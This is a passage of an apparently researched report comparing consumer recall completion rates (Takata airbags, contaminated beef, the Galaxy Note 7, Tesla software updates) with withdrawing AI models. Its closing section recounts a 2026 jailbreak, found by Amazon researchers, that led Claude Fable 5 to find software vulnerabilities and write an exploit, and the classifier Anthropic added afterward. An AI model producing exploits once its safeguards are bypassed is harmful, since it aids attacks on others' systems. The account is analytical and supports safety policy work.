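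In the 2025 survey, 73% agreed that shops should use loyalty card records to alert customers who had bought recalled food, and 67% said they would sign up for text messages. Probably far fewer would actually sign up. In the 2008 survey, nearly 40% said they would be interested in email alerts from the government, but only 6% had signed up for the ones it already offered. Loyalty cards look more promising because customers don't have to do anything extra to get the warning.

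GAO's *Opportunities to Improve Repair Rates for Recalled Vehicles* (2024) lists five main factors that affect whether owners get a recall repair, drawn from published research and interviews with 27 organisations, including car makers and safety groups. Three correspond closely to steps in the chain: whether the owner knows about the recall, whether the parts are available, and how convenient the repair is. The other two are the vehicle's age and how dangerous the owner thinks the defect is. Completion rates fall as cars get older and as owners wait longer for parts.

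The evidence is mixed on whether owners are more likely to respond to recalls for defects that seem dangerous. GAO cites data in which recalls for fuel system and stability control defects had higher completion rates than recalls for seat defects, which owners seem to find less alarming. But NHTSA tested thirteen possible predictors of completion rates, including whether the recall notice contained the words "crash", "fire", "death", "injury" or "serious", and none of these words was included in the final model. The words are a poor measure of how frightening a defect seems because, as NHTSA points out, even a recall for a misprinted tyre pressure label can mention a crash. The result therefore doesn't show that owners ignore danger.

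People are more likely to return expensive products, according to CPSC's 2012 report, and the simplest explanation is that the refund is larger. With cars, fear of a bill puts people off. In focus groups that NHTSA ran with 189 people in 2019, some owners, especially Hispanic owners, wrongly expected to pay for the repair, and owners worried that dealers would sell them extra work. The developer of a free model can ask people to delete it but has no purchase price to refund.

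Some firms make the remedy hard to get. In *Too Much to Recall*, a study for the US PIRG Education Fund, Murray (2024) examined the 323 recalls that CPSC announced in 2023. Of the 167 that offered a refund, 87 put at least one obstacle in the buyer's way, such as an exchange of emails before the firm would send a return label. Target asked customers to return candles for a refund of as little as $3. Saxco International recalled glass brewing jars of up to 6.5 gallons because they could break without warning, and told customers to carry them back to the shop. Other firms asked for much less. Kell Electronic refunded its $60 mini fridges if the owner sent a photo of the cut power cord.

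The most serious of Murray's cases is the Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies. Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million of them in April 2019, after about 30 infant deaths. People who had bought one within the past six months could send back parts of it for a refund, while owners of older sleepers got a voucher towards another Fisher-Price product. So few people responded that the company and CPSC announced the recall again in January 2023. By then about 100 deaths had been connected to the sleeper, at least eight of them after the original recall.

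Murray graded the terms firms offered, not how buyers responded, so the study can't show how many people each obstacle deters. Many Rock 'n Play owners might also have kept the sleeper whatever the refund, since it sent their babies to sleep. Vehicle recalls provide better evidence on convenience, because makers tried different approaches on the same recall.

### The Takata air bags

The biggest attempt to get holders to act is the US recall of air bag inflators made by the Japanese company Takata. Heat and humidity can damage the propellant over time, and the inflator may then explode when the air bag goes off, throwing metal fragments at the people in the car. The recall has grown to about 67 million inflators in vehicles from 19 makers. Inquisitr's *Honda and Toyota recall more than 1.1 million U.S. vehicles* (2026) gives NHTSA's latest US count as 28 people killed and at least 400 injured.

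The Takata airbag recalls started badly. CBS News reported that carmakers had replaced 18.5 million of 43.1 million recalled inflators, or 43%, by September 2017, although the first Takata recalls dated from 2001. The count by vehicle is different because some vehicles have two faulty inflators. Claims Journal (2017) reported that 20 million of 31.5 million vehicles, or 64%, were still unrepaired. Mercedes-Benz had the widest gap in NHTSA's data, with a completion rate of 12.2% for Takata recalls and 70.2% for all its other recalls.

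Part of the reason was a shortage of replacement inflators. NHTSA scheduled parts to go first to the vehicles most likely to kill someone, which were older cars in hot, humid places. Some of the cars were up to 20 years old. But makers were also running the recall much as they had run earlier ones, and NHTSA's 2015 orders brought in an independent monitor, the former prosecutor John Buretta, to push them to do better.

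Buretta (2020), in *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls*, compared carmakers' early efforts to reach owners with their efforts five years later. In 2016 most relied on letters sent by ordinary post every three to six months to the addresses in state registration records. The letters were usually in English only and often used technical language. By 2020 carmakers were contacting owners at least once a month by certified mail, postcard, email, telephone and social media. Most also wrote in Spanish and described the danger in plain words, and some included photographs of victims.

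Outdated owner records were one of the hardest problems. Buretta found that recalls of older vehicles typically stall at about 60% completion, and that by then the registration details are wrong for about half of the unrepaired vehicles, even if the maker updates them often. Ownership details change every year for 20% to 30% of older unrepaired vehicles.

One maker mailed letters to addresses it got from insurance companies. Each mailing led to repairs on 13% to 20% of the vehicles, compared with less than 2% when the maker used registration records. Insured owners are more likely to be driving the car, which explains some of the difference. Even so, many people who seemed to have ignored several years of letters had probably never received one.

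Who sent the notice also made a difference. Motor vehicle departments in 18 states let carmakers use the departments' logos on letters to more than 6.5 million owners. NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021) reports that the repair rate rose by 219% on average after these mailings. In Compton, California, where the local water district lent its logo, the repair rate was more than three times that in the rest of the state. After Virginia's toll road operator sent about 37,000 emails to account holders with a faulty air bag, repairs rose more than eightfold.

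These increases add few repairs, because they start from a low base and usually last about four weeks. If 5 of every 1,000 remaining owners would have booked a repair in a given month anyway, a 219% increase brings in another 11, and 984 cars still have the faulty part. The letters were worth sending, but makers had to keep finding new senders and new lists. Five of the eight makers GAO interviewed said each method seems to work less well over time.

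Some makers sent people to knock on doors. In the first trial, in Houston in late 2016, 85% of the owners whom canvassers spoke to booked a repair. That figure counts bookings rather than completed repairs, and it excludes owners who weren't home. One maker asked the owners it visited why they hadn't had the work done. Of those owners, 29% said they hadn't understood it was urgent, 29% that the car no longer ran, 28% that they didn't deal with dealerships, and 14% that they couldn't manage without the car.

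Mobile repair, in which a technician comes to the owner's home or workplace, was the most popular way to make repairs easier for owners. It accounted for 75% of completed repairs in the canvassing trials that offered it. One maker ran two trials, and the one that offered mobile repair had a completion rate 11 percentage points higher. Advertising the service also brought in people who didn't use it. When two makers promoted it, total repairs rose, although only 45% of the owners they targeted had the work done that way. Buretta suggests that offering a free visit may convince people that the fault is serious.

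By December 2020, about five years after the monitor started work, the completion rate had reached 79% for the ten groups of vehicles that had been under recall longest. NHTSA reported especially quick progress in 2018, when the number of unrepaired vehicles in the highest-risk groups fell by half. Published totals of the inflators that remained at the end of 2020 range from 11 million to 17 million, mostly because NHTSA had just added about 6 million General Motors vehicles whose recall hadn't started.

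It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from any one method, because makers were using several at once while the supply of parts improved. Buretta, who helped design the programme he was assessing, attributes the results to the combination. How the Takata recalls compare with others depends on the benchmark. In NHTSA's data, most makers had lower completion rates for Takata recalls than for their other recalls. Buretta compares them only with recalls of similarly old vehicles and finds that they were well ahead after 18 months. His comparison is the better guide to whether the extra effort worked, since old cars have low completion rates in any recall.

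The Takata airbag recall still isn't over. Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026) reports on a further batch of vehicles recalled in November 2026, about 1.1 million of them in the United States. Their inflators contain a drying agent that was supposed to prevent ruptures.

### Making it compulsory

No federal law requires American vehicle owners to get recall repairs done, and they can legally keep driving indefinitely without them. Some states have begun to use NHTSA funding to attach recall notices to registration renewals. GAO reports that Maryland sent notices for more than a million vehicles, and that owners had dealt with about 37% of those vehicles' recalls by the end of the programme. Almost half of those recalls were at least two years old, so many owners had presumably missed the earlier letters or put them aside.

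The next step would be for states to refuse to renew a car's registration until its recall repairs are done. EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Eric Green, the trustee of the fund that compensates Takata's victims, urged 56 US states and territories to require the repairs when owners renew a registration, have a car inspected or sell it.

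Australia's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), oversaw a compulsory recall of vehicles with faulty Takata airbags. Makers had to account for every affected vehicle by the end of 2020 unless the ACCC granted an extension, and state and territory governments imposed registration sanctions on cars that still had the faulty airbags. At the end of 2019, about 256,000 vehicles were outstanding, according to the ACCC's *More than 250,000 vehicles with defective Takata airbags remaining for replacement*. About a year later, the ACCC announced that the recall was 99.9% complete.

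That percentage needs some unpacking. It covers 3.06 million vehicles, and the ACCC's *Car manufacturers complete 99.9 per cent of Takata airbag recall* explains that the makers had not replaced the air bags in about 312,000 of them. The regulator deemed those complete for the following reasons:

| Reason | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| Written off or stolen | 118,020 |
| Unregistered for more than two years | 94,927 |
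| Owner did not respond | 58,198 |
| Maker could not contact the owner | 40,741 |

Without the deemed vehicles, makers had dealt with about 90% of the total. It seems fair to count a written-off car as finished, and probably one that nobody has registered for two years. It's much harder to justify counting the roughly 99,000 cars whose owners didn't respond or couldn't be found. According to Product Safety Australia, the regulator's recall website, a maker could count such a car once the maker had met its obligation to keep trying to contact the owner. If those cars count as unrepaired, the rate is about 97%.

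This is still far above the American 79%, but Australia's recall was much smaller, and the published figures don't separate the effect of the registration sanctions from that of the makers' deadline. The sanctions also continue to work after the deadline, because an owner who never opened a letter still has to renew the registration. The ACCC was working with the states to make sure that no deregistered car could return to the road without proof of a new air bag.

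### Holders who want to keep the product

The 58,198 Australian owners who didn't respond are the closest these records come to a count of people who refused, and some of them may never have seen the messages. Recall data rarely show whether someone has decided to keep a product or just hasn't got round to returning it. CPSC's 2012 report lists continued use, sometimes with more care, as one of the choices holders make if they judge the risk to be small.

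Most of the methods that worked in the Takata recall are aimed at people who are willing to act but are busy, confused or hard to find. Car owners have no reason to want a faulty inflator, and the repair leaves them with the same car, but safer. None of the four main reasons that owners gave canvassers for not getting the repair was a wish to keep the old part.

A holder who deletes an AI model gives up something that works and may get nothing in return. The Rock 'n Play recall is a closer comparison than the air bag recall, because parents lost a product they found useful and many got only a voucher. Some holders may also have downloaded the model for its dangerous ability. Suppose 1,000 people have a withdrawn model and 20 of them want it for that ability. If 90% of the others delete their copies and none of the 20 do, the completion rate is 88%, well above the 61% average for recalled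 vehicles, but the 20 people the developer was worried about still have the model.

More letters or a simpler procedure won't change that result. Australia's sanctions could reach reluctant owners because a car must be registered to be on the road and police can read its number plate, but nobody has to register a model file to run it at home.

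## How delay, age and wide distribution lower recovery

Makers recover more of a product when the defect is found early and the product hasn't spread far. While a defect goes unnoticed, people eat, wear out, resell or forget the product, or move house with it, and the maker's records of who has it become less accurate. Vehicle data strongly support this. Food data are less consistent: a study of *E. coli* recalls and a study of *Salmonella* recalls differ on what lowers recovery.

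### Older vehicles

NHTSA regards a vehicle's age as the main reason for low completion rates. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) groups recalls by the age of the oldest vehicle in each. These are the percentages that makers had repaired by the fifth quarter, by the year in which the recall began:

| Oldest vehicle | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | All five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
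| 0–3 years | 88.9 | 87.1 | 83.6 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 84.1 |
| 4–9 years | 65.7 | 66.0 | 54.4 | 60.9 | 66.2 | 62.6 |
| 10 years or more | 40.4 | 45.7 | 26.6 | 26.8 | 31.4 | 34.2 |

The decline also shows up within a single model year. In recalls whose oldest vehicles were 2015 models, makers repaired more than 70% of the vehicles in 2018 but only about 40% in 2022.

The table above uses the corrected edition of the report. An earlier web version evidently had the labels of the last two rows swapped. It shows makers repairing 62.6% of vehicles in the oldest group and only 34.2% in the middle one, which contradicts the surrounding text. It also gives a 2022 rate of 66.2% for the oldest group, but NHTSA's own appendix has no rate above 62.5% that year for any model year up to 2012, so the group's average can't be that high.

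The gap in completion rates between old and new cars is probably wider than the table suggests. About 55% of the recalls covered more than one model year, and makers report only a single total for each recall, so NHTSA files the whole recall under its oldest vehicle. Stout (2020), a consultancy that analyses recall data, points out that this raises the rates for older groups. If a recall covers 10,000 twelve-year-old cars and 90,000 two-year-old ones, and the maker repairs 25% of the old cars and 85% of the new, the recall's overall rate of 79% goes into the row for vehicles of ten years or more. Such mixing may explain why recalls from 2018 whose oldest vehicles were 2001 models have a completion rate of 85.3%.

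New cars have high recall completion rates largely because they keep going back to the dealer for servicing, warranty work or the end of a lease. The dealer has the buyer's details and hopes to sell them another car. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) describes how this connection weakens as cars lose value and change hands. Owners regularly take about 90% of vehicles to independent garages, which don't have to do anything about recalls. A survey of 715 garages found that many don't check for recalls because they lack the time or staff. In the Takata recall, completion rates almost doubled where carmakers and dealers paid garages to refer owners.

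Owner records also go out of date quickly. If every car had a 30% chance of a new owner or address each year, which is the upper end of the range for older unrepaired vehicles, a list that was never updated would be right for 70% of cars after one year and 34% after three. In practice the list would go out of date more slowly, because some cars change hands repeatedly while others keep the same owner and address. But most makers don't routinely look for new owners during a recall.

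Resale can also help, because for a few days someone knows where the car is and no one relies on it for transport. US law bans the sale of new vehicles with unrepaired recalls but allows the sale of used ones, except by rental companies. In 2018 a carmaker in the Takata recall arranged repairs at an auction facility, and about 90% of the vehicles with open recalls traded there were repaired. Major auction houses handle more than 13 million vehicles a year, so repairs at auctions could reach many old cars if sellers agreed and technicians were on site.

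### Waiting for the remedy

Completion rates also fall when the repair is late. NHTSA puts the rate at roughly 67% when owners hear within 60 days of the maker's defect filing that a remedy is available, and roughly 45% when the remedy takes a year. The earlier web version gives about 80% and 50%. NHTSA doesn't explain the change, but the lower figures fit better with an overall rate of 61%, because most recalls offer a remedy within 60 days.

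Both rates come from the fifth quarterly report after the remedy became available. That report came about 27 months after the maker reported the defect in a recall with a year's delay, and at most 17 months after in a prompt one. Owners in the slow recalls therefore had longer to hear about the problem, but a smaller share of them got the repair.

Frustration is a likely reason. GAO's 2024 audit *Vehicle Safety* cites research showing that parts shortages leave owners annoyed or apathetic. An owner who calls the dealer, learns that there is no part and gets another letter nine months later has to decide a second time to get the car repaired.

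It isn't clear how much of the 22-point gap comes from the delay itself. The Takata recalls involved both scarce parts and cars up to 20 years old, so they would lower the rate for slow recalls partly because of age. The two percentages are simple weighted averages that don't adjust for other factors.

### NHTSA's forecast

NHTSA's prediction model gives a better idea of whether delay matters in its own right, because it considers several factors at once. To choose among 13 candidate predictors, the agency used methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees and show how much each input improves the predictions. It kept only age, delay and the maker, which suggests that delay adds information beyond age, although NHTSA doesn't publish the size of each effect. The number of vehicles in the recall was among the ten predictors it dropped.

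The agency then trained eight types of model on those three factors. It compared them using five-fold cross-validation, which splits the recalls into five groups and tests every model on each group after training it on the other four. Gradient boosting performed best. It builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

NHTSA calculated a prediction for each of the 3,024 possible combinations of the three factors and put the predictions in a lookup table, which staff can use to spot recalls that are falling behind. According to GAO, NHTSA may ask a manufacturer whose recall is slow to notify owners again or to send more progress reports.

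About 61% of the model's predictions fell within 10 percentage points of the actual rate, which is a modest result because that margin is 20 points wide. Many of the larger misses involved small manufacturers. NHTSA also appears to have tested the model on the same recalls it used to build it, so the forecasts may be less accurate for new recalls.

### Contaminated beef

Seys and colleagues ran the most direct test of how delay and distribution affect food recalls, studying 172 recalls for dangerous strains of *E. coli* between 2000 and 2012, mostly of beef. They recorded the production date, how many states the product had reached, and whether it had gone to shops or to hotels, restaurants and institutions.

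Firms recovered about 33% of the product they recalled overall, or 27 million of 84 million pounds, but few individual recalls came near that rate. More than half recovered either at most 10% of the product or at least 90%, and the median was 18%.

Recovery was highest when the product had gone only to hotels, restaurants and institutions, lower when some had also gone to shops, and lowest when it had gone only to shops. Firms also recovered a larger share when the product had reached no more than two states than when it had gone nationwide, which the researchers defined as more than 13 states. These patterns make sense, since a firm that supplies 40 restaurants can phone them all and ask them to check their freezers, whereas a supermarket's customers have taken the meat home.

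Larger recalls recovered a smaller percentage of the meat, as did recalls announced longer after the earliest production date. Recovery did not differ significantly with the size of the plant, whether the meat was fresh or frozen, whether it was imported, or whether the firm later expanded the recall.

Recalls linked to illness recovered a smaller share of the meat than other recalls. They started later, covered more meat, and were more likely to be nationwide. Most other recalls began with a positive test at the plant, often before the meat had gone far. An illness investigation can't begin until people have eaten the meat and fallen ill, and investigators must then connect the cases and trace them to a plant.

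Late recalls are common in other foods too. *Food recalls associated with foodborne disease outbreaks, United States, 2006–2016* examined 226 outbreaks that involved a recall, including outbreaks of *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. The recall came during the outbreak in 27% of them and after it had ended in 48%. For shellfish and other molluscs, 67% of the recalls came after the outbreak. *Microbiological Hazards, Not Undeclared Allergens, Dominate United States Food Recalls*, an analysis of 24,761 recall records from 2013 to 2025, found that recalls trail outbreaks by roughly six months. A recall that prevents an outbreak leaves no outbreak to compare it with, so neither result shows that early recalls are rare.

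Better records can speed up the tracing, and it is hard to recall meat when nobody can identify the plant it came from. FSIS reviewed 28 investigations in which shops had ground their own beef. Six of the 11 investigations where shops had kept complete logs of what went into the grinder (55%) led to a recall, compared with two of the other 17 (12%). The numbers are small, and shops that keep good logs may be better run in other ways.

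The *E. coli* study has two weaknesses as evidence about causes. The researchers tested each factor separately, although the factors tend to occur together. Nationwide recalls were also larger, and illness-related ones were larger, later and more widespread. The results therefore can't show whether distribution, size or delay lowers recovery most. The researchers also measured delay from the earliest production date, which is a little misleading. If a plant recalls six months of output, the delay is at least six months even if the last box shipped the day before the recall, and the recall will usually be large as well. Part of the link between delay and size comes from this definition.

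A 2013 rule change has made the recovery rate harder to interpret. FSIS began requiring plants to hold any product the agency was testing for contaminants such as *E. coli* until the results came back. As a result, plants never ship some of the meat that would once have been recalled quickly and fairly completely. Seys and colleagues expected illness investigations to account for more of the remaining recalls. If so, the average recovery rate could fall while the public became safer, because the easiest recalls would no longer be counted.

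### The *Salmonella* results

*Assessment of Meat and Poultry Product Recalls Due to Salmonella Contamination* also covers 2000 to 2012, but found that the percentage of product recovered did not depend on how widely the firm had distributed it, how complex the supply chain was, how long the recall took to start or how much product it covered.

This is a problem for the idea that early detection and narrow distribution improve recovery. The study may have had too few recalls to detect the effects, or the production date may be a poor guide to how much meat people still have, but neither explanation is proven.

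The study agrees with the *E. coli* results on one point, that illness-related *Salmonella* recalls also recovered a smaller share, started later, involved more product and were more often nationwide. It is odd that these recalls were both later and less successful when delay itself showed no relationship with recovery. How the problem came to light may matter more than the length of the delay. If people are already ill, much of the meat has been sold and eaten, regardless of the date on the box.

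The best-supported finding across both studies is that firms recover more product when a test catches the problem before anyone gets hurt. The evidence that distribution has a separate effect comes mainly from the *E. coli* study. Neither study is an experiment, and no regulator could deliberately delay some recalls to measure the effect.

One British recall shows that a late start doesn't always mean a poor recovery. In December 2017 investigators linked a national *E. coli* outbreak to frozen beef burgers, which keep for at least 12 months. According to *Investigation into a national outbreak of STEC O157:H7*, the retailer contacted 57,000 customers directly, and about 19,000 of the 30,252 units (63%) were destroyed. People had already fallen ill, but many of the burgers were still in freezers and the retailer knew who had bought them. Seys and colleagues found no difference between fresh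 and frozen meat, so the customer list may have mattered more than the burgers being frozen.

Delaying the recall of a model gives people more time to copy the file, and each holder can keep using it for as long as the file exists. Model files aren't used up as meat is, so more of the original copies may remain to be recovered in a late recall. An open-weight model is distributed nationwide, and usually worldwide, from the day the developer publishes the weights, and the developer has no equivalent of the car dealer who sees the owner every year.

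The meat industry rule most worth copying is therefore probably that plants hold product until test results arrive. A developer that finds a dangerous ability before publishing the weights has nothing to recall. Giving the weights to a few known organisations first would be the closest equivalent to supplying only 40 restaurants, provided none of those organisations shared the weights.

### Recalled goods back on sale

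Recalled stock that has not yet been sold can still reach customers. In May 2026 Walmart recalled about 165,000 Mainstays fabric dressers, priced at about $80, because they can tip over and trap a child if they aren't fixed to the wall. It repeated the recall on 27 August. CPSC's *Walmart Reannounces Recall of Mainstays Nine-Drawer Fabric Dressers* explains that Walmart had distributed recalled dressers after the first announcement, and that consumers had bought them from four liquidators, firms that sell off retailers' unwanted stock, in California, Michigan, Indiana and Florida.

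The new notice covers about 165,250 dressers, roughly 250 more than the first, and nobody had reported an injury. CPSC doesn't say how many the liquidators sold. If they sold around 250, those dressers made up less than 0.2% of the recall, too few to visibly change the completion rate.

The case still matters for how far to trust those rates, because stock held by firms is supposed to be the easy part of a recall. If a retailer reports a dresser as dealt with and then sells it to a liquidator, it is counted as a success even though it may end up in a child's bedroom. A family that bought the dresser after the first recall had little reason to look for one, and presumably isn't in Walmart's own sales records. A withdrawn model could return to circulation the same way if someone uploads an old copy to another site under a new name.

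## Remedies that need no action by the holder

Some makers keep a connection to their product after selling it, so they can repair or disable it remotely. This removes most of the steps at which recalls lose people, and only two shares are left to multiply:

*completion rate ≈ connected × installed*

If 99% of the recalled units go online and 98% of those install the fix, the completion rate is 97%.

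### Cars that download their own repair

Carmakers can often fix software faults with an over-the-air update, which the car downloads over a mobile network or Wi-Fi. Envorso's *Over-the-Air (OTA) Update Status* (2026), which contains statistics the consultancy compiles from NHTSA data, dates the first widely recognised recall of this kind to 2014, when Tesla used an update to deal with voltage fluctuations that could start fires.

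Over-the-air recalls still follow the usual procedure, including letters to owners. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, spent years urging NHTSA to change its recall terminology. According to CarDealershipGuy (2024), a car industry news site, the agency first formally distinguished over-the-air recalls from in-person ones in December 2024.

NHTSA officials told GAO that these recalls have very high completion rates because owners have to do so little. They gave no figure, but Tesla's filings for two of its largest recalls do. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) covers Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs an attentive driver and whose controls did too little to prevent misuse. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) covers software that could fail to notice an unlatched bonnet. These are the percentages of cars that Tesla had remedied:

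| Quarterly report | Autopilot (2,031,220 cars) | Unlatched bonnet (1,849,638 cars) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 89.7 | 89.9 |
| Second | 94.4 | 97.7 |
| Fifth | 98.4 | 98.9 |
| Eighth | 98.8 | 99.3 |

By the fifth report, Tesla had fixed more than 98% of the cars in both recalls, against 61% for the major makers' recalls.

Letters to owners can't have contributed much to the completion rate of the bonnet recall. Tesla started notifying owners on 22 September 2024, and its figure for the quarter that ended eight days later was already 1.66 million remedied cars.

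The true rates are probably a little higher still, because Tesla did not deduct any scrapped, stolen or exported cars from either total in two years of reports. Some of the nearly two million cars must have been written off in that time.

The gap between 98% and 61% overstates what the connection adds, because Teslas are mostly young cars. Across all makers, the rate was 84% for recalls whose oldest vehicle was no more than three years old. The gap within Tesla is similar. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025 includes twelve Tesla recalls that had reached their eighth report. Tesla had remedied 98.6% of the 1.87 million cars in the five largest, and about 85% of the 21,000 cars in the other seven, which ranged from 26 cars to 15,869.

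The list doesn't give the remedy for each recall. A software fault tends to affect every car that runs the software, while a badly fitted part tends to affect one batch, so the large recalls were probably fixed by download and most of the small ones by hand. If so, fixing cars by download raised the completion rate by about 14 percentage points. But this estimate relies on only seven small recalls, and NHTSA warns against such comparisons.

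Over-the-air recalls were still a small share of all recalls when GAO reported in January 2024, but they now cover many cars. Envorso's *Software Recall Statistics* (2026) counts 24 software recalls in the United States between the start of 2026 and 10 March. Makers offered an over-the-air fix in half of them, and those recalls covered 85% of the 6.4 million vehicles affected. Envorso counts a recall as over-the-air if the maker's filing mentions such an update, so some of these cars may also need a dealer visit.

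As recalls that need no action by the owner become more common, the average completion rate for vehicles will rise even if owners behave exactly as before. This may already be happening. Tesla isn't one of the thirteen makers named in NHTSA's 2025 report, so its recalls presumably fall in the row for all other manufacturers. The rate in that row jumped from 40.5% for recalls begun in 2021 to 91.8% for those begun in 2022, the year Tesla began a single recall of 1.1 million cars, 99.3% of which it remedied. The jump is not good evidence that recall letters improved.

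### Installed is not the same as fixed

A software update can reach nearly every car without fixing the fault. Tesla's Autopilot update made the warnings to inattentive drivers larger, checked on drivers more closely just after they switched the system on, and suspended it for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. Tesla reported a completion rate of 89.7% in its first progress report, filed on 1 May 2024. A week later, PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) described the agency's doubts about the update's effectiveness. NHTSA was also examining a separate Tesla update, meant to prevent crashes on wet roads, after six reports of crashes.

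The completion rate counts installations, so it can't show whether an update fixed the problem. It has the same limit for dealer repairs, but a dealer who replaces a cracked part has at least removed it. The Autopilot update was meant to change how drivers behave, which is much harder to confirm. NHTSA's 2025 report puts any recall with an over-the-air remedy in its high-risk category, alongside recalls of air bags and school buses. The report doesn't give a reason, though uncertainty about whether new software works would be a sensible one.

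### The Galaxy Note 7

Car owners want the update or at least don't mind it. Samsung's 2016 recall of the Galaxy Note 7 phone is a better guide to what a manufacturer can do over a connection when holders want to keep the product.

Soon after the phones went on sale, some of their batteries caught fire. By mid-September Samsung was asking owners to return the phone or exchange it for another model (Fortune, 2016). Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, were telling passengers not to bring the phone on flights. Samsung also planned a first software update, for South Korea only, to limit how far the battery could charge.

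Samsung's exchange of Galaxy Note 7 phones went slowly at first. Fortune reported in late September that Samsung had postponed the phone's return to South Korean shops by three days because too few owners there had come forward, and that reports of fires continued. Then the replacement phones proved dangerous too. Samsung stopped selling the phone worldwide on 10 October and ended production the next day. That month the FAA banned it from all aircraft after one exploded on a Southwest Airlines flight.

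*Samsung* (Weiss, 2016), an article on the technology site eWeek, reported that owners had returned about 85% of the phones by early November. Samsung then made the remaining American phones unpleasant to use with an update that capped charging at 60% and displayed a recall message every time the owner turned on the screen. SamMobile (2016), a news site about Samsung products, reported that phones in Europe, South Korea and Australia already had the 60% limit, and that network operators in New Zealand had cut the phones off.

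On 9 December Samsung said that owners had returned more than 93% of the American Galaxy Note7 phones. MacRumors' *Samsung to Brick Unreturned Galaxy Note7 Devices With Software Update* (2016) quotes Samsung's plan to release an update, starting on 19 December, that would stop the phones charging and prevent them from working as mobile devices. Owners could still get a refund or another Samsung phone. By January the return rate was above 96%, which Mishra (2017), in *More than 96% Galaxy Note 7 units have been returned to Samsung*, took to cover only the United States. PhoneArena's *Galaxy Note 7 return rate hits 90%* gives a worldwide figure of 2.7 million returns out of 3.06 million phones sold, about three months into the recall.

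Samsung's final update, which disabled the Galaxy Note 7, can account for at most three points of the 96% return rate, because Samsung had reported 93% ten days before the update began. PhoneArena's *Over 96% of recalled Galaxy Note 7 units have been returned* credits the update with more, saying that returns rose from about 85% to 96% after Samsung disabled the phones. Those three points were still over 40% of the owners who had held out until then. In the previous month, with the charging cap and the constant reminders, slightly more than half of the remaining owners had returned their phones. Other pressures, including the flight ban and the refund, applied in both months, so neither figure measures the effect of the updates alone.

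Most of the recall's success came before Samsung restricted any phones in the United States. The phone was expensive, its owners had bought it only weeks earlier, and the fires were widely known, a combination few products share.

Mishra mentions owners who refused to return the phone despite repeated warnings, but nobody seems to have published a count of them or their reasons. The last update stopped their phones from charging, which took away whatever use they had hoped to keep. It also made the return rate a poor measure of the remaining danger, since a phone that can't charge is much less likely to catch fire, even if it is never returned. The danger came mainly from phones that were neither returned nor updated, and the published figures don't include their number. Once the return rate passed 96%, the US Department of Transportation evidently thought the risk was small enough to stop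 requiring airlines to warn passengers about the phone before boarding.

### Switching off a hosted model

Samsung still had to send something to each phone, whereas the provider of a hosted model only has to stop answering requests. A case from June 2026 shows how quickly a provider can do this and how much disruption it can cause.

On 9 June the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

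According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The company couldn't check users' nationality as they made requests, so it cut off everyone. Its other models kept running.

The programmer Simon Willison had a script send a short greeting to Fable 5 about once a minute. His log, posted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), shows the model answering normally at 9:58 p.m. and unavailable a minute later, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. The log covers one user's connection, and others may have lost access earlier or later. Anthropic also sold the models through cloud companies. Amazon's cloud business said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC.

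Anthropic completed essentially 100% of its model withdrawal in an evening, without sending anyone a notice. Tesla needed two years to update 98.8% of the cars in the Autopilot recall, and the Takata recall took five years to reach 79% completion in its oldest groups.

### What it cost

The order was aimed at foreign nationals, but Americans lost the models too. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Fable 5 was handling a software project well for a reviewer at the technology site ServeTheHome. The project stopped when the model disappeared, because Anthropic's older models were much less accurate at it. Mythos 5's users, security teams protecting their own and other people's systems, lost the tool Anthropic considered the best at finding software flaws.

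Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

The fault behind the shutdown was fairly narrow, at least in Anthropic's account. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The government's side is harder to assess because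 it never published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out three days after the shutdown.

Anthropic brought the models back with a newly trained classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks dangerous ones. It reported that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of attempts. This was equivalent to an over-the-air repair, and every user got it at once. As with Autopilot, the completion rate doesn't measure how good the repair was. The 99% applies to one technique, and Anthropic expects people to find others. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so legitimate users still had some minor inconvenience after the models returned.

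Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it could also look for people who had used the technique before the shutdown. A manufacturer recalling a product normally can't find out who has already been harmed by it, let alone who has misused it.

### Who decides

A mistaken withdrawal can do more harm when it needs no action by the holder. If NHTSA pushes a manufacturer into an unnecessary recall, many owners ignore the letter, and most who respond lose an afternoon. An unnecessary order to switch off a hosted model affects every user within hours, and none can decline.

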